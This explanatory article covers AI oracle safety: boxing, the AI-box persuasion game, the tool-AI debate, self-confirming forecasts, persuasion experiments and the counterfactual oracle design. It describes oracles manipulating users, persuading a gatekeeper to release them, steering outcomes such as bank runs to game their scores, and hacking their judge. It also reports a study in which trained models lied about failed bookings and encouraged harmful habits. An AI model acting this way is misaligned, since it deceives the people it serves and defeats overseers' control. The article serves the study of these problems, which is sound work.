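# Counterfactual and Low-Bandwidth Oracles: Restricting a Powerful AI to Answering Questions

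## What an AI oracle is, and the early debate on its safety

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence that can only answer questions, over a single output channel such as a line of text on a screen. It cannot send messages, spend money or operate other machines. The idea is part of the debate about what to do with AI systems far more capable than people. Such a system could do great harm by acting on goals that differ from those of its makers, so one long-standing proposal is to let it give advice that only people can act on. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

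Advice can also do harm, because people act on it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two designs meant to prevent this. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a short list. Both designs build on terms and a debate that are some years older.

### Question, answer and reward

Suppose a baker wants to know on Friday whether she will sell more than 150 loaves on Saturday. She types the question into an oracle that has her past sales and the weather forecast, and it answers "yes" or "no". She reads the answer and decides how much dough to make. On Saturday evening, a program checks the answer against the day's sales and gives the oracle a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

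A reward is a number designers use to score what a system has done, and they build or train the system to maximize it. An episode is one run of the oracle, from the question on Friday to the reward on Saturday evening.

On Friday the oracle cannot know which reward it will get. It can only work with expected value, the average of the possible rewards with each weighted by its probability. If it puts the chance of selling more than 150 loaves at 70 per cent, "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7 and "no" an expected reward of 0.3. A system that maximises expected reward answers "yes", and the baker gets the best guess available. (The sum leaves out the fact that the baker reads the answer before she makes the dough. That omission turns out to matter a great deal.)

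Boxing means confining an AI so that its answers are its only effect on the outside world. The baker's oracle might run on a computer in a locked room, with no network connection and a screen that can show one word. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that writers often assume an oracle is boxed, and sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles. The terms are distinct, though, because a program that only answers questions can run on an ordinary networked computer, and engineers can box a program built for some other job.

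### Talking a way out of the box

An early objection to boxing was that, however secure the box is, someone has the power to release the AI, and a sufficiently clever AI might persuade that person to do so. In 2002 Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned this objection into a game. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't release the AI, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum.

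Yudkowsky played twice that year, in March against Nathan Russell for $10 and in July against David McFadzean for $20, and both men let him out. At the time he accepted only opponents who favoured boxing as a safety strategy and who said they could not imagine what an AI might say to change their minds. His essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* recounts that people then began to offer him thousands of dollars, and that his next three opponents seemed more curious than convinced that an AI could not persuade them. By his account, he won the first of these three games and lost the other two, after which he stopped playing.

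Five games can show very little. The same man played the AI in all of them, and the rules forbid either side to reveal the conversation without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought anyone who read the transcript would say that this particular argument would not have worked on them. As a result, outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the three gatekeepers, or whether it would persuade anyone else. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do bear on the claim that no words could ever get a particular person to open the box, since one honest release by someone who insisted on this counts against it. But a $10 bet is no basis for estimating how often a supervisor would give in if the danger were real.

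Other people have since played the game with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a win for the AI. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the AI player failed to get out after two hours and twenty minutes. By then, though, the gatekeeper had granted the AI, within the fiction of the game, access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to live video from people's mobile phones. Yudkowsky's rules still count this as a win for the gatekeeper, because the AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Accepting the blueprint of a device that a real AI could obviously use to escape does not count as a release. The game therefore tests only whether the AI can persuade the gatekeeper to release it, and ignores anything else a supervisor might do because of an answer.

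### The dispute over "tool AI"

*Thinking inside the box*, published by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in 2012, was the first long scholarly treatment and considered the whole arrangement rather than only the gatekeeper. They argued that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit for machines, and that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might be flawed. Nobody had found a general way to make those goals safe, but an AI that only answers questions seemed a more tractable case. They examined several methods of control, including physical security, limits on which questions to ask, and "utility indifference", which means arranging an AI's goals so that it gains nothing either way from some specified event. They concluded that even this narrow case presents considerable challenges, including social engineering by the oracle.

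In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. It explained why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked on "Friendly AI", an AI with goals in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky objected that writers on oracles started from the wrong picture, an agent trapped in a box with a goal of its own that its keepers must frustrate. He proposed a tool instead, and gave Google Maps as an example. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users can take that route, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking them would serve.

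Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the calculation in a form that a person can follow, including the action's likely consequences and the next-best alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can write "display" in place of "execute". Karnofsky held that nearly all existing software allows this and that it should be the default picture of advanced AI as well, though he said he was not highly confident about whether intelligence as such always divides into these steps.

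His best argument was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the safety proof of a "Friendly" AI. A tool lets people look at a plan before anything happens and correct the program if they dislike it. Some expected developers to build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that such developers would already be ignoring ordinary caution and were unlikely to wait for a theory of friendly goals.

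Yudkowsky answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He disputed that software mostly makes suggestions, since computers reallocate memory without user approval and trading programs place their own orders. But his main objection was to the word "display". A chess program's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human reader can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The program must therefore select, from a vast number of possible explanations, one that will leave the user with the right beliefs. To do this, it must model the user, predict how each possible message would affect the user's mind, and choose a message on that basis. Its output then depends on the predicted effect on a person, so the outcome depends on how the designers define a good effect.

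Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter on the forum. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will die of it soon and unavoidably. The patient kills himself, the disease is gone, and the cost of treatment is zero. A designer might try to fix this by scoring the outcome for the patient instead, but then the program may tell him something false whenever the falsehood leads him to do what it scores as good. Scoring his happiness would favor answers that talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase and that every attempt to turn it into mathematics would raise problems of the same kind, though he did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

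Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more precise proposal. A program would compute a plan and print it using a fixed routine that does not choose words for their effect. Another fixed routine would answer the user's questions about the plan's consequences. People would study the output, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that any fixed routine could explain an alien, superhuman plan without reasoning about which statements would help a human understand it.

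This is the main point on which Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree. Karnofsky is clearly right about a road map, because the routine that draws the route has no goal that depends on where the user drives, and the user can see the roads. His case weakens as plans become too complex for a reader to check, and those are the plans for which people want a superhuman adviser. Yudkowsky showed that a designer can easily write a dangerous explainer, but he did not show that a safe one is impossible.

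Bostrom took up the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI into "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, a sovereign pursues broad aims in the world without waiting for commands, and a tool is software with no goals of its own. According to the chapter summary in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool or a rational agent that can act only by answering.

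The case for the oracle is that it suits confinement better than the other castes do. According to unsigned reading notes on the book, Bostrom counted in its favour that boxing applies to it fully, that its makers need to convey less about human intentions, and that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful for answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Several oracles could also check one another. His objection was that an oracle would give its operator power, with little protection against the operator's folly. He was less favourable to tools, arguing that a strong enough search for solutions behaves much like a goal, and that an openly agent-like design may even be easier to predict. A participant in the discussion *Superintelligence 16* replied from practical experience that nobody who runs a modern constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions,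 expects an agent to emerge during the run.

### Leaks and answers

The debate often failed to distinguish two ways a boxed oracle can do harm. The first is a leak, in which the system affects the world by some route other than its answers, such as a forgotten network cable or a flaw in the software that confines it. The second is harm through the permitted answers themselves. This includes the case where a gatekeeper opens the box because of what he has read. The result looks like a break-out, but the confinement held until the oracle's answers led him to open it.

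In the bakery example, even a one-word answer can do damage. Suppose the room is sealed and the screen can show only "yes" or "no". If the oracle answers "no", the baker makes dough for 120 loaves, so she cannot sell more than 150 and the answer is certain to be right. The oracle's expected reward is 1, compared with 0.7 for "yes", but the baker loses a good Saturday's trade. This is manipulation, meaning that the oracle chooses an answer for its effect on readers or events rather than for its accuracy or usefulness. Sealing the room more securely would not help, because the harm comes through the answer, which the oracle must give to be useful.

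Leaks are still a real problem, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are far from boxed, because their developers give them tools to run code and act on other computers. In 2026, several AI agents gained access to the internet during cyberattacks by agents of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the boxing is perfect, with no leaks, and ask what an oracle could still achieve through its answers. It might feign benevolence, use blackmail or bribery, or give replies that nudge events towards its release. They also assume the pessimistic side of the argument over tools, treating the oracle as a reward-maximising agent of unlimited intelligence. They reason that a method that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones.

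## Why an oracle would manipulate people through its answers

The baker's oracle had a reason to answer "no", because giving that answer made it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a more extreme case, in which one of the possible answers gets the oracle out of its box.

### The escape output

In their model, an episode has a single step. Someone asks a question, and the oracle chooses one output from the set o1, o2, … , on, e. The outputs o1 to on are ordinary answers that end the episode with an ordinary reward. The output e is a message that always eventually leads somebody to release the oracle, and release brings strictly more reward than any other result. A system that maximises reward therefore chooses e, whatever the question.

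Release would let an oracle get a high reward because the reward is only a number that a program writes down. An oracle released onto the baker's computer could make that program write down a 1 every Saturday, however many loaves she sold.

The conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst case, in which e exists and the oracle has unlimited intelligence, because they did not know how powerful AI might become, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions users would take. The model is a test for designs and does not estimate how often a real oracle would try to escape.

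Suppose instead that the baker's oracle is unsure whether e would work, and that a failed attempt earns 0 because it does not answer her question. The honest "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7, so the attempt is worth more only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. If the oracle were certain of the right answer, honesty would earn 1 and no attempt could earn more. An oracle that maximises a capped reward over a single episode may therefore have little to gain from escape, but it can still gain from less ambitious kinds of manipulation.

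### Better scores without escape

Suppose the baker now asks how many loaves she will sell, and a program scores the answer by squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, so a lower score is better. Squared error is popular because a forecaster minimises it, on average, by reporting the average outcome it expects. That holds only if the forecast does not change the outcome.

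When people act on a forecast, the outcome depends on it. Write x for the number the oracle announces, f(x) for the average outcome once it has announced x, and g(x) for the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around that average. The expected squared error is then

(f(x) − x)² + g(x)²

The actual outcome is f(x) plus a random deviation that averages to zero. The squared error is therefore the sum of the squared gap between f(x) and x, the squared deviation, and a cross term that averages to zero. The average squared deviation is g(x)² by definition.

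If nobody reacts to the forecast, f and g are constants. The oracle can then reduce the first term to zero by announcing the true average, but it can't change the second. If people do react, it can lower the first term by choosing an answer that moves the outcome closer to the forecast, and the second by choosing one that makes the outcome less variable.

Suppose Saturday demand is normally distributed with a mean of 150 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, and the baker makes exactly as many loaves as the oracle predicts. If it predicts 150, she sells out on half of all Saturdays and has loaves left over on the other half. Her sales average about 142, and the expected squared error is 200. If it predicts 100, she sells out nearly every week and the error drops below 1. If it predicts 0, she bakes and sells nothing, and the error is zero. A real baker would ignore a forecast of no sales,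 so the oracle does best by predicting the lowest figure she will still act on. The oracle in this example has this incentive even though its only goal is accuracy and it isn't trying to leave its box.

### Self-confirming predictions

A self-confirming prediction is one that is correct once it has been announced. In the notation above, it is a prediction x for which f(x) = x, called a fixed point, and f can have more than one.

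Suppose an oracle states the probability that a bank will fail this month, and newspapers print the figure. A forecast of either 10 per cent or 99 per cent would be accurate if the oracle made it, because depositors react to what they read. If the figure is 10 per cent, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and its chance of failing is 10 per cent. If the figure is 99 per cent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, which raises the chance of failure to 99 per cent.

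The scores still differ. If failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, the squared error is (1 − p)² when the bank fails, which happens with probability p, and p² when it survives, which happens with probability 1 − p. The average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is 0.09 at 10 per cent and 0.0099 at 99 per cent, about nine times smaller, so the oracle does better by causing the run. Both forecasts match the true probability of failure, so the advantage comes entirely from the fact that a bank everyone is deserting is easier to forecast than one in mild trouble.

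Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, also use a bank run, and give a formula for it. A newspaper's AI announces a probability p, and the readers' reactions make the real probability

p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2

This formula has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under squared error, the oracle scores best by announcing 100 per cent. The real probability of a run is then 94.6 per cent and the expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for announcing either 10 or 90 per cent. The best-scoring forecast is therefore slightly false and makes a run almost certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts are generally not self-confirming.

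Dropping rewards and building a program that simply continues a sequence of observations may not avoid these problems. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) argued that if such a program's predictions go out into the world, the only correct ones are self-confirming, so a good predictor has to look for them. Armstrong also argued that we have no idea where these predictions lie unless we understand the structure of the world very well.

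In a toy market that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, a company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle announces 6, the company makes 7.8. If the oracle corrects its error by announcing 7.8 next time, the profit rises to 8.88. Repeated corrections move the forecast towards 10.5, which is the only forecast that comes true once announced and is 75 per cent more than the company would have earned with no oracle.

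Here anyone who knows the rule can work out where the predictions will settle, but a small detail can change the result. Suppose exactly 150 customers want a loaf, and the baker always makes five fewer loaves than the oracle predicts. The only self-confirming prediction is 0, because her sales fall short of any higher figure. If she instead makes five more than predicted, the only self-confirming prediction is 150. Someone who knew everything about her customers but didn't know this habit couldn't tell which prediction to expect.

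### Which oracles have the incentive?

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim that "most Oracles" will be motivated to manipulate their users to gain control. They do not count Oracle designs to support "most", and it is hard to see how anyone could. We can instead ask which objectives and training methods make manipulation advantageous to an Oracle.

An oracle has an incentive to manipulate its readers only if its objective depends on something they can influence, such as prices, elections or bread sales. An oracle that forecasts an eclipse gains nothing by distorting the date, because nobody can change when the eclipse happens. Scoring the oracle on something other than accuracy does not help if the score still depends on the readers, as with user satisfaction or the patient's happiness in Yudkowsky's example. The incentive also depends on the period over which the oracle counts its rewards. An episodic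 oracle maximizes only its reward in the current episode. One that also counts later rewards can gain by steering people towards questions that are easy to answer, and might distort even an eclipse forecast to do so.

The system must also consider how its answer will affect the world when choosing it. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call an oracle that does this "consequence-aware" and one that does not "consequence-blind". They imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast comes true. A consequence-aware oracle can pick whichever forecast will score better. They worry that it might favor answers that make the world easier to predict. Because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or controlled by a hostile AI. A consequence-blind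 oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it does not choose answers for their effects.

Developers can't tell the two kinds of oracle apart from their training results. When they train an oracle on historical data, none of the outcomes depended on its predictions, so both kinds fit the data equally well. They behave differently only later, when people begin to act on the answers. Rubi and Johannes think a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely. The first claim is a judgement, and they report no experiment to support it, but the point about historical data doesn't need one.

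The incentive to manipulate also depends on the training method. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* defends supervised training, in which a program compares each answer with a known correct one. If only that program sees the answer during training, and the program is secure, the answer cannot affect what counts as correct, so a prediction scores no higher for being self-confirming. This removes the incentive from training but leaves open how the finished system will behave once people read its answers.

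Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods for training an oracle when people read its forecasts during training. The trainer records what happened after the last forecast, treats that result as fixed, and adjusts the next forecast towards it. Under suitable conditions the forecasts settle on a fixed point, but the training never compares fixed points to see which scores best. In their example of a bank run, a first forecast of 50 per cent leads to a real probability of 47.6 per cent, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts eventually fall to 10 per cent. A first forecast of 70 per cent leads to 71.8 per cent, and the forecasts then rise to 90 per cent. The procedure does not reward bank runs, but it makes one likely whenever the first forecast is above 60 per cent.

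"Most" is therefore a fair word for oracles that maximise a score and foresee how readers will react, the kind Armstrong and O'Rourke assume. Whether it is fair for trained predictors is an open question that depends on details of training that the word "oracle" doesn't specify.

### How well text persuades people

All these arguments assume that words on a screen can change what people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke gave the modest example of news aggregators that feed readers stories reinforcing their existing views, calling them very weak manipulative oracles, but much stronger evidence now exists.

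*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

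The human opponents were well prepared. The "selected laypeople" were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. Forty-three of them returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The canvassers worked for a professional fundraising firm.

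| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views shifted than the number of accurate claims.

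Limiting how much an AI can write makes it less persuasive, but an AI limited to about 50 words per message was still as persuasive as a champion debater with coaching. These experiments also did not measure the kind of influence the baker's oracle has. It gives a one-word answer without any arguments, and that answer influences her because she trusts the oracle.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 per cent.

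Most of the effect later wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. This is somewhat reassuring when an oracle has a long prediction horizon (the time between its answer and the event that determines its score) and its manipulation works only if people stay persuaded throughout. The fading offers little reassurance about the output e, because that output has to influence only one person once.

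The experiments show that AI systems of 2026 can influence people's opinions and small gifts through text alone, and do so better than experts. They do not show that any message exists that would persuade a wary supervisor to release a dangerous system. The claim that a superintelligent oracle could find such a message is still an assumption, though it is harder to dismiss than it was in 2017.

### Learning to manipulate from user feedback

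The persuasive AIs in these experiments had been told to persuade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model would learn to manipulate people without being told to. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on approval or disapproval from users simulated by other language models.

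In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to react badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users in therapy-like conversations want support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar ones appeared in the Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

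In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the change.

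Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

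Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. They rewarded the models for approval, whereas the bank's oracle was rewarded for accuracy, so the experiment does not show that training on forecasts would have the same result. But it does show that the incentive to manipulate can shape a system that has no overall plan. The training method sampled replies at random and reinforced the ones that the simulated users liked, and some of those were manipulative. The oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume would not need this trial and error, since it could work out which answers earn reward before giving any.

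## The counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

A forecast can change its own score only if somebody reads it and reacts. The counterfactual oracle can therefore earn a reward only for answers that nobody has read, which removes its incentive to manipulate readers. A random device withholds a small share of the answers for scoring, and people read the rest, so the oracle is still useful. The oracle cannot tell in advance which answers the device will withhold, so it does best by answering every question as if nobody will read the answer.

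### Forerunners

The idea came up in the comments below Karnofsky's 2012 post on the Singularity Institute. One reader asked why an oracle could not predict the future assuming it would print a blank sheet of paper. The reader added that it could also predict the future given its real answer, and attach a warning if the two predictions differed by much. Another commenter mentioned a proposal to ask for a prediction that would be accurate if a random event destroyed the prediction, but pointed out that the oracle would know people were going to ask the question again.

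Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, arrived at a similar idea while working on a different problem, the cost of having people supervise machines. In the scheme that Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes, a system consults a person before acting only with a very small probability. The rest of the time, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano's project on "Counterfactual Human Oversight". The counterfactual oracle differs from his scheme in that its rare event is the one in which nobody reads the answer.

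Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, announced a draft containing a "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and remarked that he might need better names. Armstrong (2017) called it the counterfactual Oracle and set out the mathematics in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of his paper with O'Rourke.

### One episode, step by step

Suppose the random device withholds one answer in a hundred. On Friday the baker asks how many loaves she will sell on Saturday. The oracle writes a number, which stays inside the box until the device has made its draw.

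In 99 cases out of 100, the answer goes through. The oracle gets a reward of 0, the episode ends, and the machine shuts the oracle down. The baker sees the number only after the shutdown. In the remaining case, she sees a blank screen and decides for herself how much to bake. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy of the number, reads Saturday's sales from the till, and rewards the oracle according to how close the number was. Armstrong calls this case an erasure event, although the system has to store the answer to score it.

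To test the design against a very capable oracle, Armstrong turned the problem into a puzzle about secret messages. Alice asks the questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees whatever Alice sees. The oracle knows a key and gets the maximum reward if Eve learns it. The key stands for the escape output e, the message that persuades somebody to open the box. During an erasure neither Alice nor Eve sees anything, so Eve can't learn the key. Otherwise Eve might learn it, but the episode has already ended with a reward of 0, and nothing she does can raise it.

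The design removes any reward for writing a dangerous message. It does not filter answers, so such a message could still reach the baker if the oracle happened to write one.

### The reward, and the answer that maximises it

Write F for the quantity the baker asks about, o for the oracle's answer, E for the erasure event and ε for its probability. I_E is an indicator, a number that equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

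R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule. This is a scoring formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Armstrong gives a general recipe. Take any function g whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and write g′(o) for its slope at o. Then

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

is a proper scoring rule. To see why, draw the straight line that touches the curve at o. The formula gives the height of that line at F. If the forecaster expects F to average m, its expected score is the height of the line at m. A line that touches an upward curve lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so its height at m is greatest when it touches the curve at m. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting m.

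With g(o) = o², the rule becomes 2oF − o². Subtracting F² turns this into −(F − o)², the negative squared error, so a higher score is better. The two rules lead to the same answer as long as the oracle has no influence over F.

Now write 𝔼 for an expected value and read the vertical bar as "given". The reward is zero outside an erasure, so the expected reward from announcing o is

𝔼(R | o) = P(E | o) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o)

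The random device takes no account of the answer, which means that P(E | o) is simply ε. Putting in the scoring rule gives

𝔼(R | o) = ε · [g(o) + (𝔼(F | E, o) − o) · g′(o)]

The design does its work in the term 𝔼(F | E, o), the average outcome when the machine has erased the answer o. A number that nobody has seen cannot change how many loaves people buy, so

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E)

whatever o is. The average outcome is now a fixed number, and by the argument about touching lines the oracle maximises its reward by announcing

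o = 𝔼(F | E)

The oracle's best answer is the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer. The factor ε shrinks every reward in the same proportion, so it does not change which answer is best. The oracle can no longer gain by moving the average outcome, as it could when it was rewarded for forecasts that people read.

Suppose the baker sells 10 birthday cakes in a wet week and 20 in a dry one, and the two are equally likely. If the oracle answers 15, it is wrong by 5 either way and the squared error is 25. If it answers 10, the squared error is 0 in a wet week and 100 in a dry one, an average of 50. With one erasure in a hundred, the expected reward is −0.25 for answering 15 and −0.50 for answering 10. The difference is small, but 15 is still the better answer.

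The same rule removes the oracle's incentive to give the lowest loaf forecast the baker will act on. Suppose that without a forecast she bakes 180 loaves, while demand still averages 150 with a standard deviation of 20. Her sales then average about 149, so the counterfactual oracle answers 149. Answering 100 would add about 2,400 to its expected squared error, because the oracle is scored only when she hasn't seen its forecast and so bakes 180 loaves.

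### More than one number

The baker can ask for a probability by letting F equal 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, since the expected value of such an F is the event's probability. She can also ask m questions at once. The reward is then

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

Each answer appears in only one term, and during an erasure no answer affects any outcome, so the oracle maximises the sum by getting each answer right separately. The argument doesn't limit how much the oracle writes. The baker can even obtain a conditional probability, such as the chance of high sales if it rains, by asking for the chance of rain and the chance of both rain and high sales, then dividing the second by the first.

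Armstrong also describes how to ask for the most likely value of something and its probability. The oracle names a value x and a probability o, and the system scores o against an F that equals 1 if x turns out to be the true value. This works only if g increases as o increases. Suppose the baker sells loaves in batches, and the chances of selling 140, 150 and 160 are 20, 50 and 30 per cent. Under the rule 2oF − o², the oracle does best by reporting the true probability p of whichever value it names, which gives an expected score of p². The expected scores for the three values are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.09, so the oracle names 150.

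Plain squared error would fail here. The expected score for a value with probability p would be −p(1 − p), which is −0.16 for 140 loaves, −0.25 for 150 and −0.21 for 160, so the most likely value would score worst. The oracle could get a perfect 0 by naming 9,000 loaves and assigning that answer probability 0. The two rules differ by an F² term, which was harmless when the baker fixed F, but here the oracle's choice of x determines F.

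Whatever the format, the question must be completely defined in advance, because during an erasure an automatic system has to work out the value of F without asking anyone what the baker meant. Armstrong considered letting Alice supply some of the values. He thought this would take great discipline, since she would have to enter them dispassionately and without knowing the prediction.

### The experiment with 26 companies

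Armstrong tried the scheme on the toy market in which publishing a forecast raises profits. He trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, only on erased episodes to predict the profit of a company picked at random from 26. Without a published forecast, the average profit was 23 for company A, 22 for company B and so on down to a loss of 2 for company Z, with a standard deviation of 1 for each company.

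Armstrong plotted the squared error on erased and on published forecasts during training. At the start, the published forecasts had lower error because, although they were close to random, each one moved the company's profit part of the way towards itself. For instance, if an untrained network predicts zero for every company, the average squared error is about 168 on erased forecasts and 82 on published ones.

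Training reverses this. The network learns what each company earns when nobody has seen a forecast, and the error on erased answers can fall to 1, the random variation that no forecaster can remove. The error on published answers cannot fall nearly as far, because nothing in the training moves the network towards self-confirming answers. A company with a baseline of b (its average profit without a forecast) gets a forecast of b and makes 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b on average, so the published forecast is too low by 0.3b. Over all 26 companies, the average squared error is about 15.5. The revised version with O'Rourke puts the profit of the ith company at 26 − i, and the same calculation, leaving out random variation, gives about 19.1. As expected, the error on published forecasts in Armstrong's graph never drops below a certain level.

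The design should produce this persistent error, because the network is predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. The experiment is modest evidence about safety, since the network has no model of its readers and could not have planned to manipulate them. The experiment confirms which answers erasure training rewards, but it does not show how a system capable of planning would respond.

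### Why nobody may ask again

Armstrong forbids the baker from asking again when she sees a blank screen, though that is the obvious thing to do. She must wait until Saturday's sales are in and the oracle has its reward, because what she does after an erasure determines what the oracle predicts in all the other cases. If she asks again and reads the second answer, the world in which the machine erased the first answer is no longer a world without a forecast.

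In the toy market, the protection quickly disappears if people ask again after an erasure. Suppose a company's baseline is 6 and the erasure rate is one in a hundred. If nobody ever asks again, the oracle answers 6. If people ask once more after an erasure, the first oracle predicts that they will read a forecast of 6 and the company will make 7.8, so it answers 7.78, slightly lower to allow for a second erasure. With two further attempts, the answer is 8.86. If people keep asking until they get an answer, it reaches 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that erasure was supposed to avoid. That final figure is the same however rare or common erasures are.

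A designer could tell the oracle to assume that the machine will erase every later answer too. But if each answer has a one in a hundred chance of being erased, the probability of ten erasures in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. The oracle would also be predicting how someone would behave after their machine had just failed ten times in a row.

Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would obey the ban. They expect operators to want an answer to every question and to ask again by rewording the question or splitting it into smaller ones. Even an honest operator could break the ban by accident, since answers to different questions are logically connected. If the machine erases the forecast for Saturday's bread but the baker reads a forecast for Saturday's flour, she can work out most of the missing answer.

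Paying clients whose answers are erased might reduce the temptation. Commenters on *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, considered such "erasure insurance". Erasures are rare, so a small premium on each question could fund the compensation. Insurance would help a shopkeeper who lost one forecast more than it would help a government that wanted to know whether an epidemic was coming.

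### The judge and the box

The proof needs a judge that the oracle cannot manipulate. In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Alex Turner called this a large assumption, because the judge is a physical system in the same world as the oracle. He argued that making the judge very hard to hack runs into the same problems as boxing, since the oracle would still be looking for ways to do harm. Wei Dai, the post's author, asked whether the risk wouldn't be much smaller if the machine only stored the answer and later compared it with a result from an independent source. Dai then partly conceded the point, since an oracle that wanted a small difference between answer and result could break out and change the result. A safe oracle would have to act as though it could not influence the result even when it could, and Dai called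 this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

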